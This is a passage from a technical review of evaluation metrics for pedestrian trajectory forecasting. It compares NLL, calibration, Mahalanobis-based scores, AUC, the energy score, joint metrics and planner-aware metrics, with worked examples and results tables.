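Social GAN's poor average comes mostly from ETH and HOTEL. On the other three scenes it averages 1.73, against 1.24 for Trajectron, and it scores better than Trajectron on ZARA1. Samples bunched too tightly in ETH and HOTEL would explain the large penalties there, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

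NLL also separates models with almost equal best-of-20 errors. LB-EBM had a best-of-20 ADE of 0.21 metres and FDE of 0.38 metres, while the velocity version of Trajectron++ had 0.19 and 0.41, but Trajectron++'s NLL was better by 0.73. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is because Trajectron++ outputs a mixture, whereas LB-EBM outputs a single Gaussian. They compared LB-EBM only with the velocity version, which has the worse NLL of the two Trajectron++ versions. Training on positions instead improved the NLL from −0.74 to −1.14 but slightly worsened the best-of-20 ADE, from 0.19 to 0.21 metres.

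### Paths that nobody would take

NLL depends on the density at the path the pedestrian took, so it barely penalizes a model for putting some probability on absurd paths. If a model moves 10% of its probability onto paths through walls, the density of every real path falls by a tenth and the NLL rises by only −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If a planner then draws 20 samples from the forecast, about two of them will pass through walls.

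Real models also give probability to impossible paths. *Trajectron++* reports that in one university scene, 4.6% of its model's sampled paths ran into obstacles, compared with 1.0% when the model also received a map. Removing all the impossible paths from the version without a map, and sharing their probability among the others, would improve its NLL by only about 0.05.

Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza addressed the problem in *R2P2* (2018), which forecasts the paths of vehicles. They trained their model on a sum of two terms:

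$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log \tilde p(y)\big].$$

The left-hand term is the expected NLL, which makes the model cover what road users do. The right-hand term penalises paths drawn from the model if they are implausible under $\tilde p$, an approximation of the true distribution. The weight of this penalty is β.

The penalty is only as good as the approximation $\tilde p$, and even a perfect $\tilde p$ would bias the forecast. The penalty alone is lowest when every sample follows the single most plausible path, so adding it to the negative log-likelihood favours a forecast somewhat more concentrated than the truth. *R2P2* therefore gives up some accuracy in the probabilities to get fewer implausible samples.

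### Checking the probabilities directly

NLL combines several qualities in one number, and researchers who want to know whether a model's probabilities can be trusted usually measure calibration as well. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the ellipse that should contain a share $c$ of outcomes consists of the points where

$$(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) \le -2\ln(1-c).$$

To check calibration, a researcher takes the region that the forecast predicts will contain a given share of actual positions and counts how many fall inside it. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), which forecasts vehicles, does this for shares from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points. Its expected calibration error measures the difference between the stated and observed shares.

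In the earlier example, the narrow forecast's 90% circle has a radius of 0.43 metres. If the forecast misses 20% of pedestrians by a metre, the circle contains only 80% of them, so the forecast is overconfident. The wide forecast is underconfident, because its 50% circle, with a radius of 0.59 metres, also contains 80% of them.

NLL rewards both calibration and sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. Gneiting and Raftery say that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distribution that is still calibrated. A model that ignored a pedestrian's history and always returned the spread of movements seen across the whole recording could be perfectly calibrated, but it would be of little use to a vehicle.

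In principle, training on NLL should produce calibrated forecasts. *DD-MDN* relies on this and reports calibrated uncertainty on ETH/UCY and three other datasets without any later adjustment. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* trains on 70% of its pedestrian data, then uses another 10% to find the factors for scaling the predicted covariances that minimize NLL, and tests on the remaining 20%. The two approaches are compatible because propriety concerns the expected score, and a network trained on a limited number of paths can still be overconfident about new ones.

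Calibration can also fail when a model is used in a new place. The main results of *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* come from scenes the model had trained on, so they are weaker evidence of how a vehicle would perform on an unfamiliar street.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) measured calibration and sharpness separately on ETH/UCY. Zhang and Alanwar used half of each test scene to set the size of regions meant to contain 90% of future paths, then checked the regions on the other half. On average, the regions contained 90.3% of paths for their own model and 88.4% for a Gaussian mixture. Almost any model is likely to come close to 90% when the sizes are set on data from the same scene, so the size of the regions is more informative. Their model's regions were much smaller than the mixture's in four of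 the five scenes, but larger on HOTEL.

Zhang and Alanwar's model nevertheless had a worse NLL than the mixture. They explain that its density is nearly flat around the centre of each mode, where a Gaussian has a sharp peak, and that a score computed point by point does not measure how the model links one step to the next. The point about linked steps is fair for any step-by-step score. The sharp peak is a weaker defence, because it lowers the average NLL only if pedestrians end up near it often enough, and they themselves attribute the gap to a poor fit between the shape of their model's density and the data.

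## The case for scoring every sample and every pedestrian together

Best-of-20 doesn't penalise absurd samples and NLL barely does, but a planner still has to react to them. *Social-Implicit* (Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) argues that motion planning and collision avoidance need a view of the whole forecast. Other researchers object that scoring each pedestrian separately ignores how people in the same scene move in relation to each other.

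Averaging the errors over all samples, which *Semantics-STGCNN* (2021) recommends as more accurate than taking the minimum, favours models that leave out the less likely futures, as the kerb example showed. It also favours models that spread their samples too little around a single future. Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024) prove this second bias in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score* for a pedestrian whose position along a line follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A model that reproduces the bell curve has an expected mean error of 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, while a model that puts every sample at the centre has an expected error of only 0.80σ.

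Best-of-K goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb crosses with probability $p$, and each of K independent samples crosses with probability $q$. The closest sample is wrong only if the pedestrian crosses and no sample does, or the pedestrian stays and every sample crosses. The expected error is therefore proportional to

$$p(1-q)^K + (1-p)\,q^K, \qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(K-1)}.$$

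With two samples, the best $q$ equals $p$, so the score is proper. Shahroudi and colleagues show that the best $q$ moves towards one half as the number of samples grows. With 20 samples and a true crossing probability of 5%, the forecast with the best expected score gives crossing a probability of 46%.

A better score would penalise stray samples without penalising a model for uncertainty that is really there.

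### Distance in standard deviations

Mohamed and colleagues propose measuring how many standard deviations the pedestrian was from the forecast. If the forecast has centre $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of the actual position $y$ is

$$\text{MD} = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu)} .$$

A pedestrian who ends up 1 metre from the centre of the forecast is 5 standard deviations away if σ is 0.2 metres, and 2 if σ is 0.5 metres. To measure this distance for any model, Mohamed and colleagues draw about 1,000 samples, fit a Gaussian mixture to the positions at each time step, and average the distance over all steps and pedestrians. A model scores better on this Average Mahalanobis Distance (AMD) when most of its samples surround the actual path.

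A model can also lower its AMD just by spreading its samples more widely. Unlike NLL, AMD has no term that rises with the spread. Mohamed and colleagues therefore pair it with the Average Maximum Eigenvalue (AMV), the variance of the forecast in the direction where it spreads most. They rank models by the average of AMD and AMV.

An experiment in Mohamed and colleagues' supplement shows why AMD should be used with AMV. They trained a single-path model three times and treated the mean and variance of the three outputs as a forecast. The model's average error was 1.43 metres, but its AMD was 0.93, better than that of any model in their main comparison. Its AMV was 70 square metres, equivalent to a standard deviation of more than 8 metres. That spread is hard to reconcile with the size of the errors, but AMV did reveal a problem that AMD missed. When they fitted a mixture to the same three outputs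 instead, the AMD rose to 27.65, so the score depends heavily on having enough samples for the fit.

One test of whether the usual metrics respond to the whole forecast shifted all of each model's samples by 1 centimetre and by 10 centimetres. The models' best-of-K errors changed very little or not at all. AMD and the kernel density NLL both changed, while AMV stayed the same, as it should when only the samples' position changes. A 10-centimetre shift moves some samples away from the actual path and others towards it, so the closest one may be about as close as before. A shift this small might not matter to a vehicle, but researchers often rank models by differences of a centimetre or two, and the test suggests that a much larger error in the whole forecast can leave the ranking unchanged.

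The rankings also changed. The table gives the averages that *Social-Implicit* reports for ETH/UCY. Two of the AMV averages were recalculated from the results for each scene because the printed averages do not match those results. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | minADE20 / minFDE20 | AMD | AMV | Average of AMD and AMV | KDE-based NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertTraj | 0.17 / 0.35 m | 38.4 | 0.014 | 19.20 | failed |
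| Trajectron++ | 0.19 / 0.41 m | 1.84 | 0.183 | 1.01 | −1.09 |
| Social-Implicit | 0.33 / 0.67 m | 1.63 | 0.174 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.44 / 0.75 m | 2.39 | 0.141 | 1.26 | 3.32 |
| Social GAN | 0.58 / 1.18 m | 2.47 | 0.361 | 1.42 | 2.23 |

ExpertTraj has the lowest best-of-20 errors and by far the worst AMD, although its AMD and AMV cover only three of the five scenes. Its samples lie so close together that the pedestrian's actual position was, on average, 38 standard deviations from the forecast. This is the most convincing result in the comparison, because a planner relying on such a narrow forecast would almost never account for where the pedestrian actually went.

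Social-Implicit, the paper's own model, ranks first, but this result is less convincing. Trajectron++ clearly beats it on NLL, which Mohamed and colleagues attribute to bias in how researchers estimate the density. In the paper's comparison of different versions of Social-Implicit, the ranking also depends heavily on the metric. One version had a minADE20 of 0.32 metres and a combined score of 1.11. Another had a worse minADE20 of 0.78 metres, but a better combined score of 0.97 and a better NLL.

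Averaging AMD and AMV does not produce a proper score. AMD has no unit and AMV is in square metres, so switching to centimetres would multiply AMV by 10,000 and could reorder the models. Even in metres, a forecast that is too wide can get a lower, and so better, average than the correct one. If a pedestrian's true distribution is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the correct forecast has an expected AMD of 1.25 and an AMV of 0.04, for an average of 0.65. A forecast with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres has an average of 0.38.

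Forecasts with several modes do worse. For a mixture, the formula measures distance from the mean of the whole mixture, which may be somewhere nobody goes. In the kerb example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres around each mode, the mean is 1.6 metres into the road. If the pedestrian ends up exactly at the kerb or at the 4-metre mark, the correct forecast has an expected AMD of 3.8 and an AMV of 4.1. A forecast that leaves out the crossing gets better scores on both, 3.2 and 0.25.

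### Giving the model fewer attempts

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Minimum-of-N* that best-of-K may encourage models to produce widely dispersed paths, which is impractical for autonomous driving. Their alternative still uses the closest sample, but varies how many samples the model gets.

The expected minADE for a given K is the ADE of the closest of K samples picked at random from a model's 20, averaged over all possible picks. For K = 1 it equals the mean error, and for K = 20 it equals minADE20. Li and colleagues calculate it for every K in between and use the area under the resulting curve (AUC) as the score, so a model does well if even a few randomly chosen samples are likely to include a good one. They also derived a training loss from this idea to reduce the spread of existing models' forecasts.

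If $e_1 \le e_2 \le \dots \le e_{20}$ are the errors of the 20 samples in order, the expected minimum for K samples is

$$E_K = \sum_{j=1}^{21-K} \frac{\binom{20-j}{K-1}}{\binom{20}{K}}\, e_j .$$

The fraction is the chance that sample $j$ is the closest of those picked. Adding up the curve over all 20 values of K and dividing by 20 gives each error a fixed weight:

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{K=1}^{20} E_K = \sum_{j=1}^{20} \frac{21}{20\,j(j+1)}\, e_j .$$

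AUC counts every sample, but the closest has a weight of 52.5%, the second closest 17.5% and the farthest 0.25%. The ten farthest samples have a combined weight of only 4.5%. Moving the farthest one another 10 metres away adds 2.5 centimetres to the average. AUC is therefore a compromise between the mean error and best-of-20, but closer to best-of-20.

AUC also rewards models for overstating the probability of rare events, though much less than best-of-20 does. If the pedestrian at the kerb has a 5% chance of crossing, one crossing sample out of 20 would match the true probability, but a model gets its best (lowest) expected AUC with three crossing samples.

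### Correcting the mean error for spread

The energy score starts with the mean error and subtracts half the average distance between the model's own samples:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{y}^{(k)} - y\rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{y}^{(k)} - \hat{y}^{(l)}\rVert .$$

The first term penalises every sample far from the actual path. The second reduces the penalty when the samples are spread out, and the factor of one half makes the two terms balance when the forecast matches the true distribution. Gneiting and Raftery introduced the score and showed that it is strictly proper. It needs no density estimate, and it is in metres for positions on the ground.

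The table applies four scores to the pedestrian with a 40% chance of crossing. It gives AUC as the average height of the curve, so all four are in metres.

| Samples that cross | Mean error | Best-of-20 error | AUC (average height) | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 2.24 m | 0 m | 0.40 m | 1.60 m |
| 8 of 20 (the true 40%) | 1.92 m | 0 m | 0.18 m | 0.96 m |
| 1 of 20 | 1.64 m | 0 m | 0.77 m | 1.45 m |
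| None | 1.60 m | 1.60 m | 1.60 m | 1.60 m |

The energy score is lowest for the correct forecast and rises when too many or too few samples cross. AUC is also lowest for the correct forecast among these four, but it ranks the forecast with 16 crossing samples ahead of the forecast with one, and the energy score reverses that order. Over all possible numbers of crossing samples, AUC is lowest at 9 instead of the correct 8.

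For rare events, however, the energy score differs little between a correct forecast and one that leaves the event out. If the true chance of crossing is 5%, a correct forecast has an expected energy score of 0.19 metres, and a forecast that leaves out the crossing has 0.20. NLL would be infinite for the second forecast. The energy score also measures only distance, so a sample that passes through a parked car half a metre from the actual path is penalised no more than one half a metre away on the open side.

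Shahroudi and Kull compared ways of applying the energy score to paths in an earlier paper, *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*. One treats the whole path as a single point with two coordinates per time step, so it can distinguish a model whose samples pass a tree on one side from a model whose samples zigzag through it. Another averages a separate energy score for each step. This average equals ADE for a model that predicts only one path, so it is easy to compare with older results, but it does not measure how the steps join up.

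Shahroudi and Kull tested the scores on simulated paths along a line, where they knew the true distribution. They varied the standard deviation of the forecasts from about 25% too small to about 25% too large. Every version of the energy score was lowest at or very near the correct value, while the mean errors and the best-of-K errors were lowest at the wrong spread. The energy score was nearly the same with 50 samples as with 300.

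The differences were small, though. With 300 samples, a forecast that was 25% too narrow had an energy score of 0.161, compared with 0.157 for the correct one. The version that uses only the final position reliably detected forecasts that were 25% too narrow (p = 0.001) but not ones that were 25% too wide (p = 0.30). These tests used neither real pedestrians nor trained models, so they support the theory but don't show how well the score would separate actual forecasting models. The score can also be slow to compute because it compares every pair of samples, which means 190 pairs for 20 samples and about 2 million for 2,000.

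### A scene that no sample contained

All the scores so far treat each pedestrian separately. Suppose pedestrians A and B approach a narrow gap between parked cars from opposite sides, and A goes through first while B waits. A model draws two samples of the scene. In one, both go and collide in the gap. In the other, both wait. When a sample gets a pedestrian's choice wrong, the ADE for that pedestrian is 2 metres.

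| | Error for A, who went | Error for B, who waited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1: both go | 0 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Sample 2: both wait | 2 m | 0 m | 1 m |
| Closest sample for each person | 0 m (sample 1) | 0 m (sample 2) | 0 m |

Marginal scoring takes A's path from the first sample and B's from the second, and so gives the model a perfect score for a scene that it never produced. Joint scoring averages the errors of all $N$ pedestrians within each sample before it looks for the best one:

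$$\text{minADE}_K = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_k \text{ADE}_n^{(k)}, \qquad \text{JADE}_K = \min_k \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{ADE}_n^{(k)} .$$

Joint FDE (JFDE) does the same with the final positions. In the example, JADE is 1 metre. A model with one sample in which A goes first and another in which B goes first would have a JADE of zero, although its forecasts for each person alone would be the same as those in the example.

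Joint error can never be lower than marginal error, because marginal scoring has more combinations to choose from. With 20 samples and $N$ pedestrians there are $20^N$ combinations, or 64 million for six people. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) argues that marginal scoring encourages models to include unlikely behaviour. Its example is AgentFormer, whose samples often show a standing pedestrian suddenly walking off. Only about 5.5% of the pedestrians in ETH/UCY do this, but a model's marginal score does not get worse if its samples show it too often. With joint scoring the model has only 20 attempts at the whole scene, so each one that includes unlikely behaviour leaves fewer that could match what happened.

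The usual version of NLL does not capture joint behaviour, because it calculates a separate density for each pedestrian. Weng and colleagues say that NLL does capture it, because it averages over all pedestrians. In the gap example, the usual version would give the same score to the model that makes people collide and the model that makes them take turns. The energy score could separate the two if researchers treated everyone's positions as a single vector. With final positions 2 metres apart, the collision model would score 1.29 metres and the turn-taking model 0.71 metres.

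JADE still scores only the best sample, so it ignores the other 19 versions of the scene. Weng and colleagues therefore also report a collision rate, the share of pedestrians whose forecast path comes within 20 centimetres of another pedestrian's at the same time in the same sample. This rate is averaged over all samples, so it penalises a model for each one in which pedestrians collide, however good its best sample is.

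### Seven models under joint scoring

Weng and colleagues used 20 samples to evaluate seven existing models on ETH/UCY and on drone recordings from Stanford University. They ran the models themselves, retraining them where necessary, and gave them past positions but no maps. The table shows the models' ETH/UCY averages, along with those for two versions they trained for joint accuracy.

| Model | minADE20 / minFDE20 | JADE20 / JFDE20 | Collision rate |
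|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.53 / 1.07 m | 0.59 / 1.21 m | 7.1% |
| Trajectron++ | 0.32 / 0.55 m | 0.45 / 0.87 m | 11.3% |
| PECNet | 0.30 / 0.55 m | 0.47 / 0.97 m | 9.2% |
| Y-Net | 0.26 / 0.45 m | 0.48 / 0.97 m | 11.1% |
| MemoNet | 0.22 / 0.36 m | 0.43 / 0.87 m | 9.2% |
| View Vertically | 0.27 / 0.40 m | 0.41 / 0.73 m | 7.7% |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 / 0.39 m | 0.38 / 0.75 m | 6.3% |
| View Vertically, joint training | 0.29 / 0.41 m | 0.39 / 0.68 m | 8.8% |
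| AgentFormer, joint training | 0.25 / 0.41 m | 0.36 / 0.67 m | 5.4% |

The Trajectron++ figures come from code without the data leak. The model's corrected minADE20 of 0.32 metres is close to the 0.33 that Mohamed and colleagues reported for Social-Implicit, so the gap between the two models in the earlier table is probably due more to the leak than to forecast quality.

Weng and colleagues summarise joint errors as about twice as large as marginal ones. On these averages, joint ADE is higher than marginal ADE by between 12% (Social GAN) and 95% (MemoNet). MemoNet has the lowest marginal errors of all nine models but ranks only third on JADE among the seven existing ones. Social GAN's gap is plausibly small because, as Finet and colleagues note, it uses the same random input for everyone in a scene, so the paths in one sample belong together to some extent.

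Only 0.5% of the real pedestrians came within 20 centimetres of each other, so even AgentFormer's forecasts had more than 12 times as many collisions as the recordings. Social GAN had the second-lowest collision rate among the existing models despite having the largest errors.

For joint training, Weng and colleagues added a term that adjusts the one sample with the lowest total error across all pedestrians:

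$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \min_k \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{Y}^{(k)}_n - Y_n\rVert^2 .$$

This applies the variety loss to a whole scene instead of one person. It lowered AgentFormer's JADE by 7% and its JFDE by 10%, but raised its marginal errors by about 5%. JADE barely changed on ETH, where a typical sequence contains only one or two people, but fell from 0.30 to 0.25 metres on ZARA2, where a typical sequence contains about six. AgentFormer's collision rate also fell, from 20.1% to 18.0% among pedestrians who had to avoid someone and from 10.3% to 8.4% among people walking in groups.

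Training for joint accuracy reduced collisions in only one of the two models Weng and colleagues tested, though they conclude that it does so naturally. View Vertically's joint errors fell, but its collision rate rose from 7.7% to 8.8%, mainly because of the crowded UNIV scene. In a further experiment, Weng and colleagues trained AgentFormer with the joint term but not the marginal one. JADE was no better than in the original model, but the collision rate fell to 5.1%.

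The collision figures are also in some doubt. The paper gives a second rate for each model, and the table's caption and column heading contradict each other about which rate covers all samples and which covers only the sample with the lowest JADE. Other tables identify the figures above as averages over all samples. The second rate is higher for every model, although Weng and colleagues expected the best sample to have fewer collisions than average. With joint training, AgentFormer's second rate rose from 14.8% to 15.9%.

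### Objections to joint scoring

Joint error grows with the number of pedestrians even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose each pedestrian independently chooses between two equally likely paths, and the model assigns each path a probability of one half. With one pedestrian, 20 samples almost certainly include the right path. With five, the chance that at least one sample is right about everyone is 47%, and with ten it is only 2%. These pedestrians do not interact, so the increase in joint error does not reflect how well the model represents interaction.

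AgentFormer's results show the same pattern. On ETH, its ADE rises from 0.45 metres with marginal scoring to 0.48 with joint scoring. On UNIV, with almost 26 people per sequence, it rises from 0.25 to 0.62. Some of that increase may come from unrealistic interactions, but even a perfect model would show some increase. JADE is therefore suitable for comparing models on the same scene with the same number of samples, but not for comparing a quiet scene with a crowded one. JADE also depends on which people are included, since adding those at the far end of the square makes a perfect sample less likely.

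Collision rates depend on the distance limit researchers choose. The 20-centimetre limit applies to the distance between the centres of two people, and most adults are wider than that, so some physically impossible overlaps do not count. A larger limit would catch them but would also count couples walking arm in arm. Even at 20 centimetres, 2.1% of the real pedestrians on UNIV count as colliding.

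The counting method matters even more. If two out of ten people collide at one of 12 time steps, Weng and colleagues' method gives a collision rate of 20%. The formula in Finet and colleagues' review divides by the number of pairs times the number of time steps, which gives about 0.2%. A model can also avoid every collision by keeping its pedestrians far apart, so a low rate is informative only if the paths are also accurate.

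A more basic objection is that a vehicle may not need joint forecasts. If only one pedestrian is nearby, their forecast doesn't have to be consistent with any other pedestrian's. Finet and colleagues accept that marginal accuracy and safety checks may come first in robot navigation, while forecasts for whole crowds need joint evaluation. Elsewhere in their review, though, they call joint reasoning critical for most applications, including autonomous driving.

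The difference between marginal and joint forecasts can matter with only two pedestrians. Suppose each has a 6% chance of stepping into the road, and the vehicle should slow down if the chance that at least one does is above 10%, as in the earlier planning example. If they are a couple who will cross together or not at all, the chance is 6% and the vehicle can drive on. If they are strangers who decide independently, it is 11.6% and the vehicle should slow down. The marginal forecasts are the same in both cases. A cautious planner could add the two probabilities without knowing whether the pedestrians' decisions are related, but it would then slow down unnecessarily for the couple.

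### Use in recent papers

Few papers have replaced best-of-K with any of these scores, though some report them alongside it. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Based on Social Interactions Learning With Random Weights* (2025) reports AMD and AMV as well as ADE and FDE. *VISTA* (2025), a model for forecasting several people at once, comes closest to the position described here. It still reports minADE and minFDE, but adds AUC because those two favour models that sample broadly, and a collision rate because the other metrics measure only accuracy.

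Finet and colleagues recommend using proper scores, such as the energy score, to evaluate the whole distribution, and joint metrics to evaluate all the pedestrians in a scene together. But they find that papers mostly report errors for each pedestrian separately, partly because marginal models are simpler and fit the existing benchmarks.

Model design is another obstacle. A model that outputs a fixed set of 20 paths cannot supply the 1,000 samples that AMD needs, and a model that outputs a separate distribution for each time step cannot be given an energy score for whole paths. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, from July 2026, encountered the same limitation with minADE and focused on endpoint metrics, which more existing models can support.

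## The case for scoring a forecast by its effect on the vehicle

A pedestrian is walking along the kerb as a car approaches, and two forecasts of the pedestrian's path each have an FDE of 1 metre. One puts the pedestrian's final position a metre too far along the pavement, and the other puts it a metre to the side, in the car's lane. Only the second makes the car brake. If the pedestrian instead steps into the lane, a forecast that keeps them on the pavement can have the same FDE and a much worse result.

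| Forecast | What the pedestrian does | FDE | What the car does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too far along the pavement | Stays on the pavement | 1 m | Drives on | 0 |
| In the lane | Stays on the pavement | 1 m | Brakes needlessly | 1 |
| On the pavement | Steps into the lane | 1 m | Drives on towards the pedestrian | 10 |

The penalties come from the earlier planning example. The car incurs 1 for the delay whenever it slows down, even unnecessarily, and 10 if it fails to slow for someone who crosses. Ivanovic and Pavone, in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021), say the main shortcoming of the usual metrics is that they do not capture this asymmetry, since forecasts with equal errors can have very different consequences.

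The usual metrics also weight every pedestrian equally. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one pedestrian walking ahead of the car and another behind it. The total NLL is the sum of their two scores, although the car is far more likely to hit the one ahead.

### Will the pedestrian be in the car's way?

Herman and colleagues turn the forecast into a yes-or-no question of whether the pedestrian will be inside the car's comfort zone, which they define as the space the car will cover in the next 3 seconds, or about 42 metres at 50 km/h. They based the 3 seconds on 2,238 recorded crossings. In half of them, the car was always at least 2.84 seconds away while the pedestrian was in its path.

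The share of a model's samples that fall inside the zone gives the probability that the pedestrian will be there. The car reacts if this probability is above a threshold, which Herman and colleagues set by limiting the false-alarm rate to 2.5% for forecasts 1 second ahead, 5% for 2 seconds, 10% for 3 and 15% for 4. The limit is strictest at 1 second because reacting that late means braking hard, which is dangerous if nobody is there, while an earlier reaction can be gentle. The score, In-ROI Sensitivity (IRS), is the share of real entries into the zone that the model detects within these limits.

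They tested the score on an invented pedestrian walking along the pavement towards a zebra crossing, with three possible futures. ADE here is the mean error over the whole forecast.

| Forecast | IRS (higher is better) | NLL | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.298 | 2.13 | 3.22 m |
| Wrong about the pavement | 0.298 | 4.15 | 3.06 m |
| Wrong about the crossing | 0.207 | 4.15 | 3.06 m |
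| Only one mode | 0.197 | 6.29 | 2.64 m |

The model that is wrong about the pavement and the model that is wrong about the crossing have the same NLL and ADE scores, and only their IRS scores differ.

The scores also disagreed on real pedestrians. For forecasts 4 seconds ahead, giving a model the distance to the car improved its NLL from 2.69 to 2.55 but left its IRS almost unchanged, at 93.4% and 93.3%. Herman and colleagues conclude that a score based on the vehicle's needs can prevent unnecessarily complex models. But the IRS figures rest on few cases. About 7% of the recorded pedestrians crossed the road, which would be about 35 of the 500 in the test.

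IRS does not test calibration either. If a model halved all its probabilities, the threshold that gives the permitted false-alarm rate would halve too, and the score would stay the same. But a planner that slows down whenever the probability exceeds 10% would do so less often.

### Weighting each error by its effect on the plan

Another approach keeps ADE or NLL but gives more weight to the pedestrians who affect the car's plan. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), Ivanovic and Pavone do this in three steps:

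1. They write down a cost function for driving, with terms for leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, being close to other road users now and coming close to their forecast positions. They then choose the weights of these terms so that what human drivers did in recordings comes out as a low-cost choice.
2. They calculate how much the cost would change if a road user's forecast position moved slightly. This is the sensitivity $g$.
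3. They multiply each road user's error by a weight that depends on the sensitivity, and average the results.

With ADE as the error and $N$ road users, the score is

$$\text{PI-ADE} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_n\cdot\text{ADE}_n, \qquad f_n = 1+\max\big(0,\; g_n - g_n^{\text{true}}\big),$$

where $g_n^{\text{true}}$ is the sensitivity at the road user's actual future position. PI stands for planning-informed, and other choices of $f$ are possible.

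They tested this on a simulated head-on encounter in which two forecasts had the same ADE. One veered into the car's path and had a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other veered away and had a sensitivity of 0.21. The true future had 0.57. The weights are therefore 1.33 and 1, so the forecast that veers into the car's path scores a third worse. (Ivanovic and Pavone give the difference as 25%, which is how much lower the better score is than the worse one.)

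This choice of $f$ puts extra weight on the wrong kind of error. The weight rises above 1 only when the plan is more sensitive to the forecast than to what actually happened. A forecast that wrongly puts a pedestrian in the lane therefore gets extra weight, but one that misses a real crossing would normally get a weight of 1.

Ivanovic and Pavone used the sensitivities to find where Trajectron++ makes errors on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. For vehicles, its most likely path was most accurate where the plan was most sensitive. For pedestrians, its full distribution was about equally accurate at low and high sensitivity and less accurate in between. They also found that distance is a poor substitute for sensitivity, because the people nearest the car are often on the pavement and have no effect on its plan.

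McAllister and colleagues' control-aware prediction objectives (CAPO) can give extra weight to a missed crossing. For each pedestrian $n$, they leave everyone else on their recorded path, replace that pedestrian's path with one sampled from the model, and run the planner again. The weight is the largest change in the car's controls over K samples:

$$w_n = \max_{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(y) - \pi\big(\hat y_n^{(k)},\, y_{-n}\big)\big\rVert, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_{n} w_n\,\big(-\log q(y_n)\big).$$

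Here $\pi$ gives the planner's controls, $y$ contains all the recorded paths, and $y_{-n}$ contains all of them except pedestrian $n$'s. If a pedestrian crosses but the sampled paths stay on the pavement, the planner brakes for the real path and not for the samples, so the weight is large. A pedestrian far behind the car gets a weight near zero.

McAllister and colleagues used CAPO to train models, although they say it could also serve as a metric. They tested the models in the CARLA driving simulator, where a car drove for 200 metres past pedestrians who occasionally crossed without warning.

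| Training objective | Collisions in 100 runs | ADE | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, all pedestrians equal | 11 | 2.09 m | 10.0 m/s |
| NLL, weighted by the largest change | 1 | 2.14 m | 9.5 m/s |
| NLL, weighted by the average change | 7 | 2.29 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Difference between plans only | 14 | 3.48 m | 10.5 m/s |
| None (the simulator's true probabilities) | 2 | 1.58 m | 10.5 m/s |

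Weighting by the largest change cut collisions from 11 to 1, although ADE became slightly worse. The car also drove about 5% more slowly, but speed alone is unlikely to explain the result, because weighting by the average change slowed the car even more but left 7 collisions. The model trained only on the difference between plans did worst. Errors that leave the controls unchanged don't affect that objective, so the model has much less to learn from.

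A second version of CAPO needs no access to the planner. It trains a network to imitate the car and uses the network's attention to each pedestrian as the weight. This version reduced collisions only from 11 to 9.

### Comparing two plans

The most direct method runs the planner twice and compares the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced it for object detection. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to give a probability for each place the car might be over the next few seconds. The network makes one plan from the objects that are really there ($o^*$) and another from the objects that the detector reports ($o$). The planning KL divergence (PKL) adds up the differences between the two at each future time:

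$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big),$$

where $x$ is the car's own position. A perfect detector scores zero, and so does one whose mistakes do not change the plan.

Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and nuScenes' own detection score differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Of 730 responses from online workers, 79% matched PKL's ranking. The comments suggested that some workers had not understood the task, but that would more plausibly add noise than favour PKL.

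A researcher could score a forecast in the same way by comparing the plan made from it with the plan made from the path the pedestrian actually took. This works less well than it does for detection because a pedestrian has one current position but several possible futures, and a cautious plan can be right even if the danger never occurs. The table uses the earlier example of a pedestrian with a 40% chance of crossing and a planner that slows down whenever the forecast chance of crossing is above 10%.

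| Forecast chance of crossing | Plan | How often the true future gives a different plan | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Drive on | 40% | 4 |
| 40% (true) | Slow down | 60% | 1 |
| 80% | Slow down | 60% | 1 |

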